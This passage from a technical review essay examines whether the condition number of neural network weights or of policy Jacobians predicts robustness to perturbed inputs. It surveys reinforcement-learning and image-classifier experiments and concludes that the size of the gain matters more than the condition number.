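With the penalty, PPO did better on five tasks and worse on three, including Hopper, where its reward fell by 83%. TRPO did better on six, worse on one and the same on one. The TRPO results are more encouraging, although several of the differences are tiny. If the penalty had no effect, TRPO would still do better on at least six of the seven untied tasks about 6% of the time, and PPO would do better on at least five of eight about 36% of the time. The table doesn't give the spread between agents, so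 it's hard to tell which individual differences are larger than chance would produce.

The PPO results are also hard to interpret because the ordinary PPO agents seem to have learned very little on several tasks. On HalfCheetah they averaged 9.9, while TRPO averaged 1,795.3. The penalty raised PPO's average to 941.2, the most dramatic improvement in the table, but that is still only about half of what TRPO achieved without the penalty. A small change can sometimes rescue a failing run for reasons unrelated to conditioning.

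### New levels in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game where the player must reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others. Asadulaev and colleagues trained PPO on 500 levels for 50 million steps. They used a fairly small image network on its own, with an L2 penalty on large weights, and with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They also tried a different network, IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with the figures for the ψ penalty after the arrows.

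| Agent | Training levels | New levels | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55 → 60.7 | 14 → 20 | 41 → 40.7 |
| PPO with L2 penalty | 57.2 → 61 | 18.5 → 30.5 | 38.7 → 30.5 |
| PPO with dropout | 54.5 → 60.2 | 19.2 → 20 | 35.3 → 40.2 |
| PPO with IMPALA network | 59 → 68.2 | 26 → 32.8 | 33 → 35.4 |

The penalty improved success on new levels in all four cases, the group's most consistent results, but it also improved success on the training levels. The gap between training and new levels narrowed clearly only with the L2 penalty, and it widened with dropout and with the IMPALA network. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning the game better rather than from generalizing better to new levels.

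Each figure also comes from a single training seed. Because test scores varied a lot, the group raised the number of test repeats from 5 to 20. This makes each agent's score more accurate, but it doesn't show how much scores would vary between agents trained the same way with different seeds.

Performance on new levels doesn't measure sensitivity to observation perturbations, because a new level changes the true state of the game and may require the agent to jump at a different moment. An agent could play new levels well and still fail if someone slightly altered the pixels. With image inputs, the lower limit of 1 on Q tends to raise the gain, so the penalty may have made the agents more sensitive to such changes.

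### The missing tests

Asadulaev and colleagues note that image-based agents can fail completely after small visual changes, and propose their penalty as a way to control this sensitivity. But in the preprint and workshop versions, they never add noise to a trained agent's observations and measure its reward; they use the perturbed batch only to calculate ψ. Running the finished TRPO agents again with noisy observations would have been easy, and would have tested the original idea much better than measuring their reward in normal conditions.

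These versions also report no singular values. The group considered the decomposition too time-consuming, which is a reasonable concern if it has to be repeated throughout training. But finding the exact κ for a few hundred states of a trained policy would have taken little compute. The 2019 preprint does propose computing singular values so that the method would no longer depend entirely on ε, and the workshop version calls a direct calculation "a very important experiment".

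*Exploring and Exploiting Conditioning of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Asadulaev, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) is the journal version. According to its abstract, it combines the experiments on simulated robots and CoinRun with JPO, which it compares with PPO in PyBullet. It reports "more stable and efficient reward growth" for JPO on a range of agents. The abstract mentions neither a test with perturbed observations nor a singular value decomposition. It describes JPO as estimating the condition number "directly", but this could also refer to the two-batch method.

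### Later measurements that come close

No one seems to have published a replication of this work, and no later paper appears to report κ for a policy's input-output Jacobian. A few later papers have used the same penalty or measured a related quantity.

*AR-DAE* (2020) used Jacobian clamping on a policy that turns random numbers into varied actions. On five of six simulated robots, clamping changed the best average return by less than the variation between runs. On the sixth, a difficult version of Humanoid, the return was 10,739 with clamping and 761 without it, but the standard deviation with clamping was 10,335. Without clamping, the policy collapsed to a single action in each state. Clamping probably helped by keeping the policy responsive to its random input, which is a reasonable use of clamping's lower limit but is unrelated to sensor errors.

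In *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Cherif and colleagues (2024) computed the full Jacobian while training simulated robot arms on ten tasks, one after another. They used a penalty that pushes the singular values of each weight matrix, except the last layer's, towards a common value. With this penalty, the agents learned new tasks much better. In the three task sequences they examined, the squared entries of the Jacobian were also less spread out, with fewer very large ones.

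A matrix with evenly spread entries can still have a high κ. The matrix [[1, 1], [1, 1]] has four identical entries and an infinite κ, while [[1, 0], [0, 1]] has unequal entries and a κ of 1. The average squared entry was also larger with the penalty. The sum of the squared entries equals the squared Frobenius norm, so these agents' outputs would move further under random noise of a given size. Chung and colleagues didn't test this, but the larger average suggests that a change that helps a policy learn can also make it more sensitive.

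*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) reports condition numbers for the embeddings of game-playing agents, which are the lists of numbers a network computes internally from each observation. Adding a training term that spreads the embeddings more evenly substantially reduced their condition number. This number depends on how the embeddings vary from one state to another. Even when they are spread perfectly evenly, a policy can respond to changes in some directions and ignore the rest, so a low condition number for the embeddings does not show that the policy's Jacobian is well conditioned.

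Tommaselli and colleagues had what they needed to calculate the condition number κ, but reported the effective rank instead. It was about 9.8 out of a possible 12 for both network designs when they pooled all states. This doesn't determine κ even approximately, because twelve singular values with an effective rank of 9.8 could have a κ of about 4, or an infinite κ if two of them were zero.

Other recent work separates the Jacobian by type of input. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses one Jacobian for the robot's state and another for the goal it must reach. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) shifts only the observed position of an object that a robot arm is about to grasp. It moves this position by 5 mm in either direction at 200 moments before the grasp and measures how much the arm's planned movement changes. It leaves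 out moments when the action is close to its limit, because clipping would hide the response.

It then uses a gain ratio α to compare a policy trained with noise to one trained without. Roughly, α = 0.5 means that noise training halved the response. Suppose the policy trained without noise has the Jacobian diag(10, 0.1). Noise-trained policies with Jacobians diag(5, 0.05) and diag(5, 0.1) would both have an α of 0.5, but κ would stay at 100 for the first and fall to 50 for the second. The position measurements already provide the Jacobian at each of the 200 moments, so calculating κ would not require running the policy again.

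## Condition numbers of weight matrices and the robustness of classifiers

Researchers have tested conditioning much more thoroughly on image classifiers than on policies. They have trained classifiers with penalties or constraints that lower κ, then measured how often the networks still classify perturbed images correctly, a measurement missing from the reinforcement-learning experiments. Better-conditioned classifiers were often more robust, but most of these methods also made the weights smaller. Where the two effects can be separated, κ seems to matter less than the size of the weights.

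These studies measure the κ of each layer's weight matrix, not of the input-output Jacobian J, and the two are only loosely related.

### From weight matrices to the Jacobian

For a network with three layers,

J = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁,

where the W's are weight matrices and the D's are diagonal matrices of activation slopes. If every factor is square and invertible, the largest singular value of J is at most the product of the factors' largest singular values, and the smallest is at least the product of their smallest. Dividing one by the other gives

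κ(J) ≤ κ(W₃) κ(D₂) κ(W₂) κ(D₁) κ(W₁).

The bound can be very loose. The matrices diag(10, 1) and diag(1, 10) each have a κ of 10, so the bound for their product is 100, but the product is 10 times the identity matrix and its κ is 1.

The activation factors κ(D), each a layer's largest slope divided by its smallest, are a bigger problem. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number such as 0.01, κ(D) can be 100 in every layer. For ordinary ReLU it is infinite as soon as one unit is inactive, which makes the bound useless. Savostianova and colleagues prove a similar bound for the relative condition number and give leaky ReLU a factor of 1. That factor is correct for a single unit, but not for a whole layer when changes are measured by Euclidean length. For example, leaky ReLU maps (−1, 0.001) to (−0.01, 0.001), and adding 0.0001 to the input's second entry changes the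 input by 0.01% and the output by about 1%.

The shape of the layers also matters, because perfectly conditioned layers can make a badly conditioned policy when the network widens and then narrows. A walking policy typically widens from 48 inputs to a few hundred units and then narrows to 12 outputs. For example, P = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]] and Q = [[1, 0], [0, 0.01], [0, 0.99995]] both have a κ of 1, but their product PQ = diag(1, 0.01) has a κ of 100.

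The corresponding bound on the largest singular value has none of these problems. In a ReLU network of any shape, the Jacobian's largest singular value, σ₁, is at most the product of the weight matrices' largest singular values, because ReLU's slope never exceeds 1. This holds at every input, so the product is also an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this bound is usually much too high for ordinary networks.

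### Margins and robust accuracy

A classifier scores every class and picks the highest. Its margin on an image is the lead of the correct class over the runner-up. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, use the fact that if the scores have a Lipschitz bound L, no perturbation shorter than

margin / (√2 L)

can change a correct label. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. Smaller weights help only if the margins shrink by less than the gain does. A penalty on the norm of the weights can achieve this during training, so an experiment that lowers κ and the norm together can't show which of them helped.

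Most of the studies report robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack.

### Pruned networks

Pruning a network means setting most of its weights to zero to save memory and computing time. This lowers the norm of the weight matrices, which should reduce the gain, but Feng and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell at very high pruning rates. They attributed the drop to an increase in the condition number κ, which rises because heavy pruning can leave whole rows or columns of zeros.

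Their method, TSCNC, uses adversarial training, in which the network learns from images perturbed to increase its errors. It prunes the weights whose removal would least affect performance on attacked images, then trains the rest with what they call a condition number constraint. The table compares TSCNC with two earlier pruning methods, showing robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks, with 90% and 95% of the weights removed.

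| Dataset and network | HYDRA | MAD | TSCNC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 42.6 → 40.2 | 43.1 → 40.6 | 49.5 → 46.4 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 49.2 → 47.5 | 49.5 → 47.6 | 54.1 → 53.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 19.9 → 18.5 | 20.3 → 19.0 | 25.0 → 23.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 24.6 → 21.3 | 24.5 → 21.6 | 27.3 → 25.8 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 47.6 → 46.0 | 48.9 → 46.2 | 51.8 → 50.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, VGG-16 | 11.8 → 11.0 | 12.4 → 11.4 | 15.6 → 14.4 |

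TSCNC performs best in every comparison, but its constraint penalizes the norm of the weights rather than their condition number κ. For each layer, it adds log(τ + ‖W‖_F²) to the loss, with τ = 0.0001. The gradient of this term is 2W/(τ + ‖W‖_F²), which is proportional to W, so a training step on the penalty alone multiplies every weight in the layer by the same factor, slightly below 1. This lowers the norm but doesn't change κ. Feng and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps κ down because it limits the largest singular value, but it also shrinks the smallest by the same factor.

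They did find a lower κ in the networks trained with TSCNC, presumably because the rest of the training responded to the smaller weights. When they trained the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 without the penalty, robust accuracy at 95% pruning was 45.6% instead of 53.5%. This is good evidence for penalising the norm of a pruned network's weights, but we can conclude little from it about κ, because the norm and κ both changed.

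It's also doubtful that heavily pruned networks do badly because of a high κ. A column of zeros makes κ infinite, but it only means that one of the layer's inputs has no effect on its output, so an error in that input isn't passed on. A simpler explanation is that these networks have lost too many weights to classify well. When pruning increased from 90% to 95%, the accuracy of MAD's VGG-16 on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images fell from 81.4% to 71.6%.

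Feng and colleagues also offer a theorem linking κ to robustness:

½ L/‖W‖ ≤ κ(W),

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores. In the linear layer y = Wx that their proof uses, a perturbation changes each score by at most ‖W‖ times its length, so L ≤ 2‖W‖. The left side of the theorem is therefore never above 1. Since κ is never below 1, the inequality is true of every matrix and reveals nothing about κ. Rearranged as L ≤ 2κ‖W‖, it is just a weaker version of L ≤ 2‖W‖. With ‖W‖ = 10 and κ = 100, the theorem limits L to 2,000 and the simpler bound limits it to 20.

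When pruning reduces ‖W‖, L falls too. For example, halving every weight halves both, so their ratio stays the same. The theorem therefore doesn't show that pruning must raise κ sharply, although it has been read that way.

### Low-rank networks

Another way to compress a layer is to write its matrix as W = USVᵀ, where S is a small r × r matrix and U and V have orthonormal columns. All the nonzero singular values of W are then in S. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, train such networks with the penalty

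R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖, where α² = ‖S‖²/r

and both norms are Frobenius norms. α² is the average squared singular value, and R is √r times the standard deviation of the squared singular values. It is zero only when they are all equal. Schotthöfer and colleagues prove that

κ(S) ≤ exp(R(S) / (√2 σ_r²)),

where σ_r is the smallest singular value of S. The bound confirms that κ approaches 1 as R approaches zero, if σ_r doesn't vanish, but it is too loose to estimate κ. One of their unpenalised layers had singular values from 2.78 down to 0.82, a κ of 3.4. The bound for that layer can't be lower than about 186.

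The experiments tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 and UCM, a set of 2,100 aerial photographs. The compressed networks had 73% to 96% fewer parameters than the originals. The attack takes one step in the direction that most increases the classification loss.

| Dataset and network | Attack strength | Uncompressed | Low-rank | Low-rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, VGG-16 | 0.1 | 76.4% | 72.4% | 78.7% |
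| UCM, VGG-16 | 0.3 | 55.0% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| UCM, vision transformer | 0.3 | 89.7% | 62.5% | 69.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.3 | 35.0% | 28.7% | 32.8% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.3 | 32.1% | 30.3% | 38.1% |

The penalty helped in every case, though the gains may be slightly overstated because Schotthöfer and colleagues reported the best-performing penalty weight for each network and type of attack. They also applied the penalty to an uncompressed VGG-16, where its effect depended on the penalty weight. At an attack strength of 0.3, robust accuracy was 55.0% without the penalty, 48.9% with a penalty weight of 0.01, and 68.0% with a penalty weight of 0.1.

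The penalty does not hold the norm fixed. Halving S reduces R to a quarter without changing κ, and an identity in the paper's appendix implies that a small step down the gradient of R always shrinks ‖S‖ unless R is already zero. The comparison that motivated the penalty did not hold the norm fixed either. The unpenalised low-rank layer had a κ of 3.4, compared with 2.0 for the corresponding uncompressed layer. Its largest singular value was 49% higher and its smallest was 13% lower, so most of the rise in κ came from a higher worst-case gain, which could explain the loss of robustness on its own.

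Savostianova and colleagues came closer to a clean test. After each training step, their method, CondLR, computes the root mean square of a layer's singular values and forces them all into a narrow band around it. If the band has zero width, this sets κ to 1 and leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged, although the next training step can still change the norm. They compared CondLR with ordinary training, with two methods that keep full-size weight matrices orthogonal, and with DLRT, a low-rank method without any limit on κ. These are the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1:

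| Training method | κ of each layer | Weights removed | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no limit | 0% | 90.9% | 46.4% |
| Orthogonal, Cayley SGD | 1 | 0% | 89.7% | 45.1% |
| Orthogonal, Projected SGD | 1 | 0% | 85.8% | 41.2% |
| CondLR | 1 | 50% | 91.3% | 41.6% |
| CondLR | at most 1.1 | 50% | 91.2% | 52.1% |
| CondLR | at most 1.5 | 50% | 90.0% | 48.7% |
| DLRT | no limit | 50% | 83.7% | 32.3% |

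Limiting κ clearly helped the low-rank networks, but a κ of exactly 1 was worse than a κ of up to 1.5, and neither orthogonal method beat ordinary training. But with 80% of the weights removed, a κ of exactly 1 gave the best result of the three CondLR settings. If κ itself determined robustness, one would expect a more consistent pattern.

### When κ and robustness part ways

Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024), in *(Almost) Smooth Sailing*, had earlier tried a similar penalty, equal to half the difference between a matrix's largest squared singular value and its average squared singular value. They applied it to the first layer of a small handwritten-digit classifier and tested the network on images with random noise stronger than the image. In an appendix, they repeated the experiment with an ordinary penalty on the squared Frobenius norm.

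| Penalty | Weight of penalty | κ of first layer | No noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43 | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| Uneven singular values | 0.001 | 9.4 | 98.4% | 62.5% |
| Uneven singular values | 0.01 | 4.6 | 98.1% | 63.6% |
| Uneven singular values | 0.1 | 1.45 | 96.8% | 74.3% |
| Uneven singular values | 1 | 1.53 | 96.5% | 84.3% |
| Frobenius norm | 0.001 | 56 | 98.3% | 74.2% |
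| Frobenius norm | 0.01 | 242 | 98.3% | 76.9% |
| Frobenius norm | 0.1 | 4,044 | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| Frobenius norm | 1 | 4,020 | 97.7% | 82.8% |

The norm penalty raised κ almost a hundredfold, and the network handled strong noise steadily better. The penalty on unevenness lowered κ from 43 to 4.6 and made the network worse. This penalty's best result came when its weight rose from 0.1 to 1, which added ten percentage points of accuracy but barely changed κ. The penalty also gets smaller when the whole matrix shrinks, so the norm may be responsible for this gain too. With milder noise, as strong as the image, the norm penalty raised accuracy from 93.8% to as much as 95.1%, while the penalty on unevenness never improved it.

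Adversarial training can also raise κ. Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, found that it increased the highest κ of any layer in a digit classifier from 17.6 to 121.8, while accuracy under their strongest one-step attack rose from 2.4% to 87.3%. Their own penalty, which pushes normalised weight matrices towards orthogonality, cut κ to 3.7 but raised accuracy under that attack only to 2.8%. It helped more against weaker attacks, in one case raising accuracy from 79.1% to 87.6%.

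Combining the two gave 97.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, but that figure is suspicious because the same network scored only 96.6% when the attacker could change each pixel by a third as much. An attacker with the larger allowance can also use the smaller perturbations, so the one-step attack must have missed some harmful perturbations.

*Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which adversarial training reduced the variance of each layer's singular values. This finding and that of Singh and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If two singular values go from 10 and 5 to 2 and 0.1, their variance falls from 6.25 to 0.9, but κ rises from 2 to 20.

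Trockman and Kolter provide the best comparison at a fixed norm. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose layers had no singular value above 1. Some classifiers had orthogonal layers, whose singular values are all 1, while others had layers with only the upper limit. They attacked the classifiers with perturbations of length 0.14. Certified accuracy is the fraction of images whose margin guarantees the correct label at that length.

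| Layers | No attack | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal (Cayley) | 75.3% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| Orthogonal (BCOP) | 75.1% | 64.6% | 58.3% |
| Upper limit only (RKO) | 74.5% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| Upper limit only (CRKO) | 73.9% | 66.0% | 57.5% |

The orthogonal layers gave slightly better guarantees, but the others did slightly better under actual attack. Trockman and Kolter suggest that the benefit may come from controlling the Lipschitz constant rather than from orthogonality. Dividing each layer by its largest singular value, a cruder way to enforce the limit, did worse, with 71.7% accuracy without an attack and 55.7% certified accuracy. They point out that this can make the other singular values vanishingly small. Layers with very uneven singular values may therefore be harder to train, even if the unevenness doesn't make the trained network fragile.

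Lowering the κ of a policy's Jacobian while keeping the largest singular value fixed would even increase the policy's response to random sensor noise, as in the earlier comparison of four Jacobians.

### From labels to actions

A policy with discrete actions works much like a classifier, so the formula with the margin and L gives a perturbation length below which an Atari player's choice of button is guaranteed not to change. The main difference is that a changed button, unlike a changed label, may be harmless, because both buttons may be about equally good.

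A policy with continuous actions has no margin, so any perturbation outside the null space changes the action slightly. Brau and colleagues accordingly define robustness more generally as keeping the change within some tolerance. If a joint target can safely be off by 0.06 rad and the policy's Lipschitz bound is 3, sensor errors of length up to 0.02 are safe. Multiplying the policy's outputs by ten would reduce this limit to 0.002, whereas multiplying a classifier's outputs by ten would not change its predictions. κ does not depend on the overall scale, so it should be even less informative about continuous policies than about classifiers.

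Results about images may also depend on the structure of images. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) reports that common image datasets lie close to a low-rank set, and that classifiers amplify perturbations that leave this set more than equally strong ones that stay within it. Errors in the 48 readings of a walking robot may not have the same effect as perturbations to an image.

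Computing the exact Jacobian of a policy with a dozen outputs takes little compute, so there is no need to analyze its weight matrices instead. The Jacobian includes the activation slopes and how the layers' sensitive directions line up, which the κ of a single layer leaves out. Training can also reduce a classifier's gain further than a policy's, because a policy still has to respond to real changes in the robot's state.

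## What changes when a policy's Jacobian is made smaller

A policy may be brittle because its Jacobian is large. Researchers have tested this explanation much more often than the one based on the condition number, κ. They trained policies with smaller Jacobians, then checked how smoothly the policies acted or how much reward they lost when noise was added. Smaller Jacobians mostly helped, although some policies did worse on clean observations. But none of these studies measured κ, and their methods can raise it, lower it or leave it unchanged.

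### Three ways to limit the gain

The most direct method adds the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian to the training loss:

L_total = L_PPO + w‖J‖_F².

Xie and colleagues used w = 10 for every motion they trained. Other methods need a more carefully chosen weight. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) adjusts the weight automatically during training.

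A second method penalises ‖∇ₓ log π(a|x)‖², where π(a|x) is the probability of the sampled action a given the observation x. This penalty needs only one reverse pass per observation. *DAMP* (2026) uses it to train a walking humanoid. For a Gaussian policy with centre μ and a fixed covariance Σ, Christie and colleagues show that the gradient is JᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ). Averaged over sampled actions, its squared length is the trace of JᵀΣ⁻¹J. If every joint's action has the same standard deviation s, this trace equals ‖J‖_F²/s², so the penalty is a noisy estimate of the Frobenius penalty.

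If training can adjust s, it can lower the penalty without changing J, because the penalty has s² in its denominator. Doubling s, for example, cuts the penalty to a quarter. A robot that uses the centre μ after training would then be as sensitive to observation perturbations as before.

The third method builds a Lipschitz bound γ into the network, so that ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ γ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for every pair of observations. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, stack layers whose gain can't exceed 1, then multiply both the network's input and its output by √γ. The bound holds however the network is trained. Wu and colleagues point out that training against an adversary gives no such certificate.

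The simplest way to bound a layer's gain is spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. The Sandwich layer instead limits the joint gain of two matrices and the activation between them, so one matrix can stretch its input if the other compensates. This allows a wider range of weights under the same bound.

### What each method does to κ

Suppose a policy's Jacobian J is diag(10, 1), so its condition number κ is 10. The table shows what one step on each penalty would do if it could change J directly. The last row shows what a Lipschitz bound allows.

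| Method | Singular values afterwards | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius penalty | 9 and 0.9 | 10 |
| Log-probability penalty, equal spread | 9 and 0.9 | 10 |
| Log-probability penalty, first output more precise | 6 and 0.98 | 6.1 |
| Log-probability penalty, second output more precise | 9.84 and 0.6 | 16.4 |
| Penalty on the sum of the singular values | 9.5 and 0.5 | 19 |
| Lipschitz bound of 5 | at most 5 each | 1 to infinity |

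The gradient of ‖J‖_F² is 2J, so the Frobenius penalty shrinks all singular values by the same factor. The log-probability penalty does the same only if all outputs have the same standard deviation. In the third and fourth rows, the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, so this penalty gives the first output 25 times as much weight as the second. Penalising the sum of the singular values subtracts the same amount from each, which, as Christie and colleagues note, pushes the small ones towards zero. A Lipschitz bound puts no lower limit on the smallest singular value.

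In real training, the reward also pulls on the Jacobian. As a simple model, suppose the reward is highest when a singular value equals τ, and that moving it to σ costs a(σ − τ)². With a penalty of wσ², the best compromise is

σ = aτ/(a + w).

Suppose the two singular values are τ = 10 and τ = 1, with w = 1. If a = 1 for both, they shrink to 5 and 0.5, and κ stays at 10. If a is 1 for the stronger response and 0.1 for the weaker, they shrink to 5 and 0.09, and κ rises to 55. If a is 0.1 for the stronger response and 1 for the weaker, they shrink to 0.91 and 0.5, and κ falls to 1.8. All three policies are less sensitive than the original. So if κ falls during such training and the policy becomes more robust, the fall in κ may not be the reason.

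### Smoother motion

Xie and colleagues trained a simulated human with 28 joints to imitate recorded movements. They measured smoothness but did not measure reward under noise. One measure was the percentage of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human control. The table gives this percentage, averaged over three training runs.

| Training method | Walking | Backflip | Table-tennis footwork |
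|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Frobenius penalty | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Log-probability penalty | 9.5 | 33.5 | 21.0 |
| Frobenius penalty, linear policy | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The linear policy is the network described earlier that outputs a matrix K, which multiplies the robot's state to give the action.

The Frobenius penalty clearly made the motion smoother. The log-probability penalty did little, but it may have been too weak for a fair comparison. Both penalties had a weight of 10, but the paper's formula for the log-probability penalty is ‖Jᵀ(a − μ)‖², without Σ⁻¹, and the sampled actions had a variance of 0.01. If the code matches this formula, the penalty's average value was 0.01‖J‖_F², a hundredth of the Frobenius penalty.

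The main drawback of the Frobenius penalty was slower training. An ordinary network needed almost twice as many iterations with it, and each iteration took longer, so training took about three times as long. The linear policy avoided this slowdown. It also controlled a real Spot robot, whose sensors are noisy, but the paper does not compare it with an unpenalised policy on that robot.

Another of their experiments is more informative about κ. They set the smallest singular values of K to zero and checked whether the simulated human could still perform each motion. It walked as well with the largest 14 of the 28 singular values as with all of them, and it still walked with only two, though less well. The backflip needed 20 and the footwork 18.

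Setting even one of the 28 singular values to zero makes κ infinite, but it can't make the action respond more to any observation error, because it only removes part of the response. The walking policy performed no worse with an infinite κ, and its immediate sensitivity didn't increase. This is fairly direct evidence against treating a high κ as a warning sign, although Xie and colleagues didn't test the reduced policies with added noise.

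### Reward under noise

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured action change and reward for several smoothing methods, with ten training runs per method. One method, LipsNet++, penalises the norm of the Jacobian. Their own method, CATS, penalises the change in action from one step to the next, which is approximately ‖J(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ)‖. CATS therefore limits the Jacobian only along the direction in which the robot's state is moving.

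The table shows the average reward on clean observations before the arrow, and the average reward with random noise of up to half a standard deviation in each reading after it. PPO and SAC are the underlying training algorithms.

| Robot and algorithm | No smoothing | LipsNet++ | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2,658 → 1,343 | 1,878 → 1,228 | 3,002 → 1,743 |
| Hopper, SAC | 2,656 → 1,114 | 2,570 → 1,384 | 3,046 → 1,846 |
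| Walker, PPO | 3,510 → 1,652 | 2,344 → 2,109 | 4,071 → 2,427 |
| Walker, SAC | 4,189 → 2,902 | 4,419 → 3,692 | 4,714 → 3,583 |

Under noise, LipsNet++ kept a larger share of its clean reward than the unsmoothed policies in all four rows. On Walker with PPO, it lost 10%, compared with 53% without smoothing. But with PPO its clean reward was about 30% lower, and on Hopper it still scored below the unsmoothed policy under noise. Careless tuning probably doesn't explain these lower scores, since Ahn and colleagues tried eight settings. The averages are uncertain, with 95% intervals often wider than ±20%.

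CATS kept its clean reward in every row. On Hopper, noise changed its actions about as much as it changed those of LipsNet++, so lower sensitivity alone doesn't explain the reward that LipsNet++ lost. Ahn and colleagues suggest that LipsNet++ suppressed useful responses by limiting sensitivity in every direction. They also explain that CATS reduces sensitivity to noise because, when two states can lead to the same next state, it pulls both of their actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other.

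Their measurements also show how accurate the first-order approximation is. For CATS on Hopper with PPO, increasing the noise sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.3 standard deviations, increased the mean squared action change 35-fold, close to the 36-fold increase expected from a linear policy. The Jacobian therefore seems to describe this policy's average response well, even for fairly large noise.

Barbara and colleagues tested policies with built-in bounds on a pendulum task and on Pong. The pendulum policy has to swing a weight upright and keep it there. With a bound of 4, its reward without an attack was −157, compared with −153 for an ordinary network. The bounded policy kept the pendulum upright under a small attack that made the ordinary network fail. A bound of 3 was strict enough to harm performance.

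For Pong, the last two columns give the smallest noise and the shortest chosen perturbation found that made each policy lose. These sizes are on different scales, so they can't be compared with each other. The "highest gain found" comes from a search over perturbations, so it is a lower bound on the true maximum.

| Network | Bound γ | Highest gain found | Clean score | Noise needed | Attack needed |
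|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 |
| Sandwich | 20 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 30.8 | 99.2 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.9 | 19.5 | 35.0 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 4.2 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 |
| Cayley | 10 | 9.0 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | 2.8 | −19.4 | not tested | not tested |

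An attack on the Sandwich network with a bound of 10 had to be at least ten times as large as one on the ordinary network to have the same effect, and the Sandwich network performed almost as well on clean observations. This is the best evidence here that limiting the gain makes a policy more robust. A network trained using spectral normalisation with the same bound never learned to win.

The relationship isn't proportional, though. The highest gain was more than 100 times smaller in this Sandwich network than in the ordinary one, but the noise needed to beat it was less than twice as large. Pong's actions are discrete, so robustness also depends on the margin between the best two actions, which can shrink along with the gain. The Sandwich and spectral-normalisation networks with bounds of 100 had almost the same highest gain, but the spectral-normalisation network lost to an attack half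 as large. It also played worse without an attack, so it started with a smaller lead.

The results also give little support to κ as a predictor of robustness. Cayley layers have weight matrices with a κ of exactly 1, but the Sandwich network was more robust at a Lipschitz bound of 10. At a bound of 20, Barbara and colleagues found that the Cayley network did better against the attack but worse against noise. This is only weak evidence against κ, because the κ of the layers doesn't determine the κ of the whole Jacobian.

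### A penalty on a vision-language-action model

Vision-language-action models are large networks that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In *RobustVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one using reinforcement learning with the log-probability penalty. They capped the penalty so that a few extreme gradients couldn't dominate, and added a second penalty on changes in the average action between training updates. Their theoretical limit on the lost reward contains the norm of the Jacobian multiplied by the size of the observation error, but not κ.

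The table gives success rates in percent on simulated manipulation tasks. OpenVLA-OFT is the original model, and RIPT-VLA is a version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning without the two penalties.

| Change to the camera images | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 40.2 | 39.5 | 42.1 |
| Rotation | 75.1 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| Colour | 95.9 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| Covered patches | 95.2 | 95.0 | 95.7 |
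| Patches of noise | 96.4 | 95.6 | 96.9 |
| Average | 80.6 | 80.8 | 82.6 |

RobustVLA's average is 1.8 percentage points higher than RIPT-VLA's, mostly because of its results on shifted and rotated images. The shifts were up to 30% of the image size and the rotations up to 30 degrees, much too large for the Jacobian at the original image to describe their effects. The penalty also used the derivative with respect to embeddings inside the model, because the derivative with respect to the pixels would have taken too much memory. It therefore didn't directly limit how sensitive those embeddings were to the image.

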